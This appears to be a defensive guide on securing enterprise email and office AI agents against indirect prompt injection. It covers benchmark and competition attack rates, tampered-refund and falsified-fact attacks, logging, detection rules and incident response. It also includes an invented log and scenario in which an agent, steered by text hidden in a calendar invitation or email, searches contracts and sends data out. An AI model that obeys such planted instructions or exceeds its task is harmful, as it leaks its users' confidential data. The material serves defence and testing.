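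A second model writes a new attack for every run and revises it for up to five attempts. Without a filter, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash, with six other models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in between. Price and size were a poor guide to resistance. The second most resistant model, with attacks succeeding in 63.7% of scenarios, was GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models tested.

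These rates are high partly because Dingeto and Leeney kept only those of their 1,731 candidate scenarios in which an attack had at least partly worked on Claude Haiku 4.5, and because they counted partial successes. They describe the absolute rates as upper bounds and put more weight on how the models rank. Their employer benefits from demand for filters, but when a second model rejudged 178 of the attempts, it agreed with the first in 92% of cases and, if anything, found harm more often.

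About 65% of the successful attacks worked on the first attempt, so even a short test finds a lot. Two other types of attack, which tried to make the agent alter other fields or use other tools, succeeded in at most 2% of cases on any model because the user had explicitly limited the task, for example to updating only the description. A company's own tests should therefore include the vague requests that employees actually type, since carefully worded requests make the agent look safer than it is.

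In 50 scenarios where the agent read hostile content in one service and acted in another, attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 68% of the time.

### Attacks that tamper with the task

Most benchmarks plant an instruction that diverts the agent to a different task. An attacker can often do better by leaving the task alone and changing its result. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents 90 such cases, built in November and set in an office, a software project and an online marketplace. In one, a user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains a false reason for paying $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so only the amount looks wrong.

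For each case, the researchers wrote several attacks with the same harmful result but different reasoning. Some simply demanded the larger refund. Others misstated the refund policy, claimed that the system couldn't process a lower amount, or asserted that the authorised total was higher. The researchers ran 1,433 attacks on each of five models and also measured how often the agent completed its ordinary tasks.

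| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detecting and removing injected text | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against rules | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Progent barely helped, because a tampered refund uses the tool that the task requires. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but also blocked most of the legitimate work, although the researchers wrote its rules and a company might write more workable ones. The detector seems to be the best compromise, but its results depended heavily on the type of attack. With it in place, 2.4% of attacks that demanded a different outcome succeeded, compared with 12.1% of those that misstated the current facts. A company that tested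 the detector only with the first type would greatly overestimate how well it works.

The study also defines an attack as content that tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. For example, a supplier has authority over its own delivery date but not over the bank account that the company has on file. Before testing, the purchasing team can list the authoritative record for each important value, and testers can then plant a conflicting value in an email. The requests in the study always named the authoritative record. Employees seldom do that, so attacks could well succeed more often in daily use.

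Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, found a similar weakness in AI-written compliance documents. They had five models use source documents to produce safety summaries, quality reports, customs records, product records, maintenance orders and tables of suppliers' offers. They inserted hostile instructions in 3,000 trials, and the instructions succeeded in 65.1% of them. Three small open-weight models, each above 83%, raised the average considerably. Half of the trials placed the instruction in the user's prompt, and the other half hid it in a document, where it succeeded 57.0% of the time.

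Success rates varied widely by type of attack. Telling the model to replace a true fact with a false one worked in every trial on GPT-4o. It worked in 45% of trials on the most resistant model, a version of Claude Sonnet, which almost never obeyed instructions to override its task or leak data. Watson and colleagues checked the results by searching for known words in the output and did not measure whether the documents were otherwise correct. Their findings are still a good reason to put falsified facts near the top of the list of outcomes to test for, because controls on sending may never catch a wrong figure in a supplier comparison.

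### What the makers report

Makers test their models for prompt injection before release, and buyers look at those figures first. Comparable public figures are hard to find for the newest models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4), so the most useful ones cover models from the summer of 2026.

Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, released in July, are the strongest. They come from a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 and, in the same comparison, 20.0% after 15 attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A commentary on the next system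 card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a further improvement.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against direct attacks in OpenAI's tests, but higher rates against attacks that came through tools and outside content. The second route is the one that matters for mail. In 2025, SecurityWeek reported that an adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

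These numbers show progress, but a buyer can't use them to rank products. In Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, for example, Claude Opus 5 did much better than Claude Sonnet 5, which attackers beat in 5.9% of cases after 15 attempts. The order reversed in a test of agents that use a web browser, where the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5. The two tests used different tools, attacks and goals.

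Safeguards outside the model also change the figures. With Anthropic's input scanner and action blocker on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Companies that use the model through another product may not have those safeguards. Even with them, 129 clean results would be consistent with an attack success rate of up to 2.3% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), and the scenarios are not a random sample of what attackers will try.

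Developers also choose which test results to disclose. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers and found that only one had published how attack success grew with repeated attempts and how the results changed with safeguards on and off. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a 2% success rate covers one attempt or many, or whether safeguards were on.

### A public competition

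Competitions give a partial check on the makers because the attackers are competing for a prize. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes one run by Gray Swan in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, about 3.2% of the time. This rate is per submission, including clumsy early tries, so it is not comparable with a share of scenarios beaten after 15 attempts.

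Attackers succeeded against every model at least once. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that resistance varied sharply between models and did not consistently follow their general ability. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was much less common. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios.

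The competition is independent of any single AI developer but not of the industry. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan built it with the UK and US government institutes and with developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was repeated several times in 2026. Gray Swan has since launched a three-week bug bounty for the complete software in which agents run, which should be closer to what companies use than a bare model in a test scenario.

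### Why a company still needs its own test

A published rate applies only to the combination of model, tools, instructions, safeguards and attacks that was tested. The purchasing manager's agent has a different combination. It may have a connector that no benchmark includes, a standing instruction to act promptly on supplier requests, and a mailbox in three languages. Its recipient list may also make it much safer than the model alone. A company can use the maker's figure to choose which models to try, but not to predict how often its own agent will leak a quote.

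The six agencies are more pessimistic about agent security testing as a whole. They warn that many evaluation methods are immature, that results vary by scenario and can change with small differences in wording, and that tests only partially capture real conditions. They consider reliable validation "nearly impossible" because of these gaps. OpenAI gave a similar caution in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intended. It said that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

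Even if validation is that unreliable, red-teaming is worth paying for because a test is much better at finding faults than at proving their absence. A successful attack is solid evidence that something needs fixing, whatever the quality of the statistics. But a decision to release an agent shouldn't rest on a clean result alone, since that is weak evidence of safety.

### Criteria for release

It seems best to rely as little as possible on the model's test results to prevent the worst outcomes. Testers can check a control outside the model by replacing the model with a short script that tries the forbidden action. If the script asks the mail server to send a quote to an unapproved address, the server should refuse. Testers don't have to trick a model first, and a fixed rule that works will normally give the same answer every time, unlike a model. They can then try other ways of sending the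 quote, such as calendar invitations and shared links.

The following criteria are a proposal for an agent like the purchasing manager's. The numbers don't come from any standard, and the agent's owner should settle them before testing begins, when nobody knows which ones the agent will fail to meet.

| What the test covers | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Severe outcomes that a control outside the model should prevent, such as mail to an unapproved address | The control blocks every attempt, including those made by a script |
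| Severe outcomes that depend partly on the model, such as sending one approved supplier another's quote | No completed effect in 300 varied attempts for each outcome, with several days for testers to adapt |
| Less serious outcomes, such as an incomplete summary | A success rate below the ceiling that the owner has accepted |
| Ordinary tasks | At least 90% of the tasks that the agent completes with the protections off |
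| Alerts and shut-off | Every severe attempt raises an alert, and staff can stop the agent and disable its tokens within the agreed time |

The second row is the weakest, because a clean result is still consistent with a failure rate of about 1% and is little evidence about attacks that nobody tried. If a single failure would be intolerable, the company should add a control that moves the outcome into the first row, such as separate sessions for separate suppliers. If no such control is available, the agent should not have the ability that makes the failure possible.

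A false bank account number in a summary is a severe outcome, and rules about recipients will not catch it. The control is the accounts team's check against the supplier record, so testers should include that step. They can plant a false account number, let the summary reach a colleague playing the role of the accounts team, and see whether the payment goes through.

### Fixing and retesting

Once a fix is in place for a successful attack, testers should retry the original attack, several rewordings and the same attack through other routes, because the fix may block only the original wording. If a hidden line in an email made the agent share a folder, they should try hiding the instruction in a calendar invitation and a scanned page as well. They should also repeat the ordinary tasks to check that the fix hasn't broken any of them.

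Changes that need a new approval also need new tests, but not always the full set. A new tool or permission may create harmful outcomes that weren't on the original list, so testers need to add them and try the new tool in combination with the old ones. After a change to a filter or the standing instructions, testers need to rerun the saved attacks and the ordinary tasks, and try some new attacks. A new model needs the full adaptive test, because the old attacks show only whether the old faults remain. The rise from 11% to 81% occurred on a model that was much more resistant to known attacks than its predecessor.

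Attacks are still worth saving, especially any that beat a resistant model. CAISI's finding about transfer suggests that those will often work on a weaker model too, so a company can use them as a quick check when it considers moving to a cheaper model.

Providers sometimes change a hosted assistant without telling customers, so a company can run a small fixed set of tests every week, perhaps 50 saved attacks and 50 ordinary tasks, and look for a sudden change in the results of either. This won't measure the agent's security precisely, but a jump from no successful attacks to five would be good evidence that something had changed and would justify a full test.

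The six agencies recommend being able to return to an earlier version known to behave well if a retest fails. A company that runs its own agent can keep the previous model, instructions and settings. The provider of a bought assistant may have withdrawn the old version, so the company's quickest option may be to remove the agent's sending tools until the new version passes.

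## Logging an agent's actions and detecting misuse

Red-team tests show what testers could make an agent do before its release. After release, the security team needs logs to see what the agent actually does, and ordinary mail and file logs are not enough. They might show that the purchasing manager's account opened a contract at 9:02, but not whether the manager asked for it or a stranger's calendar invitation caused the agent to open it.

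### What to record for each action

To reconstruct one action, an investigator needs answers to seven questions:

- Who asked for the task, and in what words?
- Which agent acted, and which versions of the agent and its model?
- What had the agent read, and who wrote it?
- Which tool did the agent call, and with what details?
- Where did the data go?
- Which rule or person allowed the action?
- What changed as a result?

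Investigating an agent's actions will probably require logs from more than one system. OpenAI describes three sources. The gateway that checks access requests logs what the agent tried to do and with what authority. The computer the agent ran on logs the state of the agent's software at the time. The harness, the software that connects the model to its instructions and tools, can log the purpose of the action and the credentials used. All three should record the same task number, because matching entries by time is unreliable when one employee runs several tasks at once.

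The log should record the model version, to show whether odd behaviour began when the provider changed the model. It should also record the author of each item the agent read, which is easy to leave out and hard to recover later. It should identify the exact text the agent read, since a meeting's organiser can edit the invitation afterwards.

### A calendar invitation that leads to a file search

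In this invented log, the manager asks about tomorrow's meetings, and an outsider has put instructions in one meeting's description. Every entry also records the manager's identity, the task number, and the agent and model versions.

| Time | What the agent did | Source or destination | What allowed or stopped it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:11 | Received "What meetings do I have tomorrow?" | Manager | Manager's sign-in | Task began |
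| 09:02:13 | Read tomorrow's calendar | Five entries, one from an outside organiser | Calendar permission | Entries entered the prompt |
| 09:02:19 | Searched files for "renewal prices" | Purchasing library | Manager's file permissions | Eight matches |
| 09:02:22 | Opened a confidential supplier contract | Purchasing library | Manager's file permissions | Contract entered the prompt |
| 09:02:27 | Tried to answer the invitation with a note | Outside organiser | Recipient list refused it | Nothing left the company |
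| 09:02:30 | Answered the manager | Manager's screen | No approval required | Correct list of five meetings |

The order of these entries looks wrong because the agent began searching for a file six seconds after an outsider's text entered the prompt, although nobody had asked for one. Most of the entries would look normal by themselves, and the manager had no reason to report anything because the agent's answer was correct.

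The log doesn't prove that the invitation caused the search. One of the other four entries might have mentioned renewal prices, and the agent might have been trying to help. An analyst would have to read all five entries to find out. The log does show that the agent was misconfigured, because it could search with all of the manager's file permissions when the task needed only the calendar.

### Turning the log into detection rules

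One rule for this case would raise an alert if, within a single task, the agent reads something an outsider wrote and then tries to contact an address that nobody in the company has written to in the past 90 days. The rule has to count attempts as well as completed messages, or it would have missed the refused reply. It also has to cover invitations and shared files. Checking only the manager's history, instead of the whole company's, would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

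A rule against unrelated searches is harder to write because someone has to define "unrelated". The simplest way is to list the tools and locations each kind of request normally uses, such as only the calendar for a question about meetings. Alternatively, a second model could compare the request with each search. It should see only the request and the search, because the invitation might steer it too. The attacker may still have influenced the search words.

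| The rule raises an alert when the agent | What it misses | Ordinary work that sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to contact a first-time recipient after reading an outsider's text | A leak to a known supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls, or through a web request | Answering an enquiry from a new supplier |
| Searches for something unrelated to the request | A search that fits a vague request, such as "deal with my inbox" | Looking up background for a meeting unprompted |
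| Sends or shares something after a filter has flagged an item it read | Any attack the filter did not recognise | Forwarding a security newsletter |
| Creates a forwarding rule or opens a file to outsiders | A leak in an ordinary message | Arranging holiday cover or starting a joint project |
| Meets several refusals in one task | An attack that needs only permitted actions | Permissions that an administrator has set too tightly |
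| Produces more than 50 log events in an hour | A small theft | Heavy use, automated workflows and testing |

The figure of 50 comes from Microsoft's June 2026 playbook for investigating Copilot. According to TechInformed, Microsoft considers more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour worth checking, but warns that the same heavy but legitimate uses can exceed that number. The invented attack produced only six entries, and EchoLeak needed only one answer from Copilot, so a rule based on volume would probably have missed both.

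How well a rule works depends on the department. Purchasing staff who deal with 60 regular suppliers will seldom set off the first-time recipient rule, but sales staff will set it off all day because their job is to write to new people. As with a filter, testing a rule on old data shows roughly how many alerts to expect. Analysts can start with tasks that set off two rules at once, as the calendar task did. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend prioritizing cases in which a safeguard fired or a human reviewer refused an action.

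Some published rules check what the employee typed. Splunk, which sells software for searching logs, has one that looks for attempts to override Copilot's instructions. It lists discussions of AI ethics, security testing and writing training material as known causes of false alarms. Another Splunk rule looks for requests for sensitive information, and research on data classification can trigger it. Such rules may catch an employee who misuses Copilot, but they would not flag the manager's harmless question about meetings. They also need the text of the prompts, which an administrator must first find, export and load into Splunk, so an alert may come long after the event.

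### Microsoft's guide to prompt abuse

In March 2026 Microsoft published a guide to detecting what it calls prompt abuse, meaning input written to make an AI system do things its designers did not intend. The guide covers three types. In a direct override, a user tries to make the assistant ignore its rules. In extractive abuse, a user tries to get private material out of it, such as every salary in a file. The third type is indirect prompt injection, and the guide mentions an attack of this kind on Google's Gemini through a calendar invitation.

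The guide has five steps, each tied to Microsoft products:

1. Find out which AI tools employees use and which sensitive files are involved. Defender for Cloud Apps detects unapproved tools, and Purview, Microsoft's data protection product, identifies the files.
2. Monitor prompt activity. Purview logs interactions with sensitive data, and a table of cloud application events captures unusual AI behaviour.
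3. Restrict access, by blocking unapproved tools and limiting which tools and devices can reach internal material.
4. Investigate and respond. Sentinel, which combines security logs, connects AI activity with outside web addresses and file use, and administrators can block accounts or change permissions.
5. Keep the list of approved tools current, extend monitoring to hidden link text, and train employees to question AI answers.

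In the example investigation, a finance analyst receives an emailed link to a trusted news site. The part of the link after the # sign, called the fragment, contains an instruction to give the article a negative slant. The analyst asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the page. The tool includes the whole link in its prompt, which skews the summary. The tool runs no code and sends no data out, but the skewed summary may lead the analyst to make a worse decision.

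This example leaves little evidence. A browser doesn't send the fragment to the website, so the site's logs would not contain the instruction. None of the rules in the table above would fire either, because the tool doesn't contact anyone or search any files. An investigator would need the original email or the tool's prompt.

The guide is less convincing on how anyone would notice the attack. Its investigation begins when the output "shows unusual patterns, biased summaries, or incomplete context", but it gives no threshold or test for a biased summary, and an accurate summary of bad news would also be negative. The guide assumes that its controls work and reports no measurements of how often they do. It also recommends removing fragments from links before the tool reads them, which is a more dependable remedy for this attack than trying to detect its effects.

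The June playbook is more useful once a team has something to investigate. An investigator following it first establishes who used the AI system, when and through which service, then which resources the system accessed, and only then considers the alerts (Microsoft, 2026). In the calendar case, this order would lead the analyst to the contract even if no filter had flagged the invitation.

### How the telemetry lists compare

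Telemetry is the data that systems record about their own activity. Two documents list the telemetry to collect from agents. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, lists 12 log attributes. OpenAI's guide for security leaders lists six minimum items. The table compares both lists with the common fields in the audit records that Microsoft provides for Copilot, which are the main evidence that Microsoft's two guides rely on.

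| What an investigator needs | Copilot audit record | Coalition for Secure AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | User | User or machine identity | Person or system that started the task |
| Agent and model version | Both | Model version only | Agent identity, but no model version |
| What the agent read | Files, emails and other items, with sensitivity labels | Retrieved documents | Relevant context, with sensitive content reduced |
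| Tool | Plugins, and the action on each item | Tool calls | Tool action |
| Where data went | No general field | No separate attribute | Destination |
| What allowed it | Policy details when a policy blocked or restricted access | No attribute | Approvals and enforcement decisions |
| What changed | Read, create or modify, and whether it succeeded | No attribute | Result and material effect |

OpenAI's list comes closest to covering the seven questions. The coalition's attributes include response time, token use and the model's confidence, which help a company that runs its own model to spot overuse or tampering but provide little information about a stolen contract. The coalition's separate list of baseline telemetry includes authorisation events, so a team that followed the whole framework would have part of the missing evidence. None of the three lists specifically includes a field for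 who wrote each item the agent read. A company that wants a rule based on text written by outsiders will have to add that field or look up the sender in its mail records.

Unlike the other lists, Copilot's records include a flag on each accessed item that shows whether Microsoft detected an injection in it. Another flag marks prompts that look like jailbreak attempts, and the June playbook treats that flag as a possible sign of an attack.

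### What a customer can get from a hosted service

Microsoft generates audit records for Copilot automatically if the company has auditing switched on. The records identify each prompt and response by number but do not contain the full text. Investigators can look for the text in Purview's tool for monitoring AI use, though Microsoft says it appears there only with the right permissions and policies. They can also look in Purview's eDiscovery tool, which companies normally use to collect evidence for legal cases. To audit AI applications from other suppliers, the customer has to turn on a service for which Microsoft charges by the number of records. Microsoft keeps these records for 180 days. The finance analyst's unapproved summariser might therefore have left no audit record.

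OpenAI gives ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers an append-only log but keeps it for just 30 days. Customers that want a longer history have to download the log continuously. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a tool that does this, lists separate tables for conversation messages, connected apps, custom agents and memory. In December 2025 OpenAI said that new entries became available within minutes. This is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to stop the calendar attack, which took 19 seconds. Only a control that acts before each step, such as the recipient list, could have stopped it.

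Providers' logs can also have gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes a flaw, now fixed, that could leave the name of a file Copilot had used out of the audit record. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log some administrative changes, including changes to an agent's sharing and authentication, for at least four weeks in 2025. Microsoft fixed this by October, but in March 2026 Datadog still found inconsistent records for two of the four kinds of change. A company can check for such gaps by having a tester open a known file through the agent, change one of the agent's settings, and look for both events in the log.

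### When misuse looks normal

In the calendar case, the manager had signed in, the access token was valid and the manager was entitled to read the contract, so a system that looks for stolen passwords or forbidden files would find nothing wrong. The six agencies warn that detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not notice an impostor using a trusted agent's identity until someone confirms an anomaly. Even if the agent has its own identity, the analyst still has to know what the manager asked for. If people can use an agent without signing in, the log may not even connect an action to a person.

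The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that a team can check an agent's account of its work against other records. For a mail agent, an analyst can compare the harness log with the mail server's log. The agencies also want agents to be unable to write to logs, since a manipulated agent could otherwise delete the evidence.

Logs can contain hostile text. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise the log of a calendar task, the assistant may read the same hostile invitation that the agent read. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers can target AI tools used in investigations and suggests running them in isolated environments. An assistant that reads logs should also have no tools for sending data or changing permissions.

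### How much to keep, and for how long

If 2,000 employees each give an agent 30 tasks a day, and each task produces eight log entries, the log grows by 480,000 entries a day. At one kilobyte each, they take up about half a gigabyte a day, or 86 gigabytes over 180 days. If every entry also included a 50-kilobyte prompt, the total would be over four terabytes. Much of this would be repetition, because each prompt in a task includes the one before it. Storing each email or file once, with a reference to it in every relevant entry, would avoid most of that repetition.

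Deleting the text would save more space, but investigators may not be able to recreate it. A model may give different answers to the same input, so the coalition advises keeping its raw output. The agencies add that changes in context or environment can also change what an agent does. If the calendar attack works one time in ten, five independent reruns will all fail 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so even five failed reruns are not good evidence that the invitation was harmless.

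Keeping everything puts employees' privacy at risk. Their prompts may mention illnesses, complaints about colleagues or planned dismissals, and a store of them would be valuable to an intruder. OpenAI advises keeping the references and decisions needed to review an action while minimising the content. The coalition's attributes, however, include the raw text of prompts and answers, subject to privacy controls.

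A company can combine the two approaches by keeping the entries without text for a year, say, and the text for 60 days in a separate store that two people must agree to open. Thirty days is probably too short for an agent with memory, because an instruction saved in one month may not affect a task until the next. If a task raises an alert, the company keeps the task's text until someone has investigated the alert. These periods are suggestions, and the company's lawyers should check them against local rules on data protection and staff monitoring. The coalition recommends setting retention goals when designing the system.

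### Reading the model's reasoning

The six agencies advise monitoring an agent's internal reasoning as well as its prompts, tool calls, memory and actions. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these can show that an agent treated an invitation as an order. The common fields in Copilot's audit records don't include reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports, based on the institute's tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

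This text is worth keeping as a clue where a company can get it, but an alert should not depend on it. The calendar agent might have written that it needed the contract to prepare the manager for a meeting, which would sound sensible even though the manager had not asked for it.

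## Responding to an incident

A playbook is a written procedure for one type of incident. It lists the signs to look for, the steps to take and who takes them. A company with an email agent most needs a playbook for incidents in which an outsider's message may have made the agent send data outside the company. The team usually learns of such an incident from an alert and has to act before it knows exactly what happened.

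Suppose on a Tuesday at 14:02 the purchasing manager asks the agent to answer the week's questions from suppliers. The agent can read mail and purchasing files, reply to approved suppliers and look up delivery-tracking pages on the web. Partway through 40 messages, it reads one from an unknown sender, searches the contract library, opens three contracts and requests a web page from a domain nobody in the company has used before. The provider's servers send the request. The company's log records the domain but not the full web address, which could contain text from the contracts.

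| When | What the team does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 14:06 | Receives the alert | The agent opened contracts after reading an outsider's message, then contacted an unfamiliar domain |
| 14:09 | Confirms the incident and sets a provisional severity | Nothing in the manager's request called for a contract |
| 14:10 | Stops the task | The agent still had 28 messages to read |
| 14:13 | Blocks new access tokens and revokes the old ones | One token would have worked until 15:02 |
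| 14:20 | Disables the connector for the purchasing department | A test request fails, as it should |
| 14:30 | Copies the message, the task log, the agent's memory and its settings | The agent saved a new memory entry at 14:05 |
| 15:30 | Searches every mailbox and agent log | Eleven employees received the message, and three of their agents read it |
| Wednesday 11:00 | Receives the full web address from the provider | Text from one contract left the company |
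| Wednesday to Friday | Removes the hostile text and decides whom to notify | Two files written by agents contain copies of the instruction |
| Following Monday | Starts to restore the agent in stages | Whether the new limits allow ordinary work |
| Two weeks later | Reviews the response | Why one task could reach both the contracts and the open web |

### Confirming the incident and rating it

The analyst compares the manager's request with what the agent did next, then reads the outsider's message. It is safest to read the message as plain text, which reveals words hidden by colour or size, and to keep it away from any AI assistant. There could be an innocent explanation. For example, a supplier might have asked about its renewal date, and the agent might have looked up the answer.

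The analyst can act before knowing whether the agent was attacked or made a mistake. OpenAI defines an agent incident as a failure or misuse that creates, or could plausibly create, an unauthorised effect. That includes an agent opening three irrelevant contracts by mistake and then contacting a strange website.

OpenAI bases severity on the effective blast radius and the completed effect, meaning what has changed, what is still active and whether other agents may be exposed. At 14:09 the analyst knows that three contracts entered the prompt, the task and its tokens are still active, and colleagues with the same agent may have received the same message. Nobody knows yet whether the contracts left the company. It seems best to assume they did, because proof would not arrive until Wednesday, and to lower the rating later if the provider's records show otherwise.

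If a control had blocked the web request, the actual effect would be much smaller and the rating lower. The team would still need to look for other recipients, since a colleague's agent might not have the same control.

### Who decides

The Coalition for Secure AI assigns the main jobs in an incident as follows.

| Job | Who does it | Who is accountable | Who gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | Nobody |
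| Investigate | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander |
| Take the model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal staff |
| Talk to outsiders | Communications staff | Legal staff | Incident commander |
| Write the final report | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal and communications staff |

The coalition presents this table as an example to adapt, and a company that buys its mail agent will have to change much of it. Such a company may have no AI engineer, and it can't take the provider's model offline. Instead, its mail administrator can disable the connector. The table also needs to include the agent's owner, such as the head of purchasing, who knows which work will stop when the agent does.

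A company could give the analyst on duty written authority to stop any mail agent for 24 hours without asking anyone, because consulting lawyers first would be too slow during an incident. A false alarm would then cause at most a day of late replies. OpenAI recommends documenting who responds, how to stop unsafe work and what must happen before the agent can resume.

OpenAI's response plan has four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The coalition's starts with preparation, detection and analysis, followed by containment, recovery and review. OpenAI's order is better for the first ten minutes of a mail incident, because the agent can do more damage while people analyse what happened. The coalition's plan is more useful afterwards, because it covers evidence, legal duties and communication in much more detail. A playbook can use OpenAI's plan for its opening steps and the coalition's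 for most of the rest.

### Why stopping the task doesn't end its access

Stopping a task and revoking its access are separate steps because different systems carry them out. The agent's harness runs the task, and it makes no more calls to the model or the tools once the analyst stops the task. But the mail and file services accept or reject the task's token, and some check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, so they may still accept it after the task has ended.

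In the example, the agent received a one-hour token at 14:02. If the analyst stopped the task at 14:10 and did nothing else, anything that held a copy of the token could still use it for another 52 minutes. That could include a second agent that the first had given part of the job.

Revoking the token without stopping the task is also insufficient. The agent already has the contracts in its prompt, and its web tool may not need a mail service token, so the agent could keep sending contract text to the outsider after losing access to the mailbox. Messages already in an outgoing queue would probably still go out.

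The analyst should stop the task first, since one command ends most of the activity. The analyst should then block new tokens, because otherwise the harness may request a replacement for each one revoked. After revoking the existing tokens, the analyst tests whether each service now refuses the agent. Some of the agent's changes remain after these steps, so someone must also look for new forwarding rules, shared links and calendar invitations.

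Changing the manager's password, the usual response to a hijacked mailbox, does little here because the outsider never had the password and tokens can outlast a password change.

OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability so that useful work can continue. Here that would mean removing web lookups and access to contracts. The analyst goes further and disables the connector for the whole department, because nobody knows yet how many agents have read the message. Once the search is complete, most employees can use their agents again.

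Software could take the first step without waiting for the analyst. OpenAI limits automatic responses to containment actions with narrow effects that people have approved in advance, and leaves serious or ambiguous incidents to people. Pausing one task when an alert fires fits those limits and would have saved four minutes in the example.

### When to contain first and when to copy first

The coalition lists "forensic copies before containment" among its measures for preserving evidence. Following this literally in the example would make the incident worse. If the agent opened a contract every 20 seconds, ten minutes of copying would expose up to 30 more.

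A team should contain the incident first if data may still be leaving and the containment step destroys little evidence. Stopping the task and revoking tokens usually meet the second condition because the log and the message remain. However, the harness may discard the running session's contents, such as temporary files, when the task ends, so the team should find out before an incident whether its product can pause a task and keep them.

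If containment would erase evidence, the analyst should copy that evidence first. For assistants with memory, the coalition's containment steps include resetting the memory and deleting the conversation history, either of which could remove the best record of what the outsider planted. The analyst can block the agent from reading its memory, copy the memory and then reset it. For the same reason, quarantining the hostile message is better than deleting it.

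The coalition's list of evidence also includes system settings, model versions, network traffic and queries to the document index. Much of this belongs to the provider when a company buys its agent, so one of the first calls should be to ask the provider to keep its records of the task. The team should also write down who copied each item and when, in case the evidence is later needed in court.

### Finding other exposed employees

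The team searches every mailbox for the sender, the subject and a few distinctive phrases. An attacker can easily change all of these, so the team also searches the agent logs for behaviour like the first agent's. Any agent that contacted the same domain, or opened contracts soon after reading outside mail, needs the same investigation.

The eight employees whose agents haven't read the message are the most urgent to protect. Their agents could retrieve the message into a prompt weeks later without anyone opening it, as in EchoLeak. Quarantining the message in their mailboxes prevents this.

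The coalition publishes a sample playbook for prompt injection that arrives through several channels. It begins with software that scans user input, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack patterns. If the scan finds an injection, the next step depends on where it came from:

- For an injection typed by a user, the playbook suspends the session and asks a person to review it.
- For one in retrieved content, it applies stricter checks to the content, ranks it lower or removes it.
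- For one in the agent's settings, it takes the agent offline.

In each case the software then alerts the security team and records the incident.

The playbook is a reasonable outline for an automatic filter, but it would handle the purchasing case badly. The agent's behaviour triggered the alert, and if the scanner found no known pattern in the message, the playbook would end there. Even if the scanner found one, the playbook would clean up the retrieved content without stopping the task. It also has no step for revoking tokens or finding other recipients, although the coalition's broader framework mentions revoking leaked keys, replacing tokens and identifying affected users.

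The coalition wrote its samples in the style of CACAO, a standard format that lets software carry out response steps. The prompt injection sample uses a "decision" step, which isn't in the coalition's own list of CACAO step types. A team would probably have to rewrite the sample before software could run it, and could add the missing steps at the same time.

### Removing text that stays behind

After a prompt injection, any copy of the malicious text that the agent can still read may start the attack again. In an ordinary breach, responders remove the intruder's access, repair the weakness and check that the intruder hasn't left another way in, but here there may be no intruder to remove and no weakness the company can repair.

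| Where the text may remain | How to find it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes and calendars | Search for the sender, phrases and attachments, including forwarded copies | Quarantine every copy |
| Search index | Ask a restricted test agent a question that would have retrieved the message | Rebuild the affected entries and test again |
| Agent memory | List entries saved or changed since the agent read the message | Copy the suspicious entries, then delete them |
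| Files the agent wrote or edited | List files changed by the agent after it read the message, and inspect their plain text | Restore an earlier version or recreate the file |

Deleting a message from a mailbox may not remove it from the index immediately, so the team should check both that the message is gone from the mailbox and that an agent can no longer retrieve it. The test agent should have no sending tools, in case it does retrieve the message.

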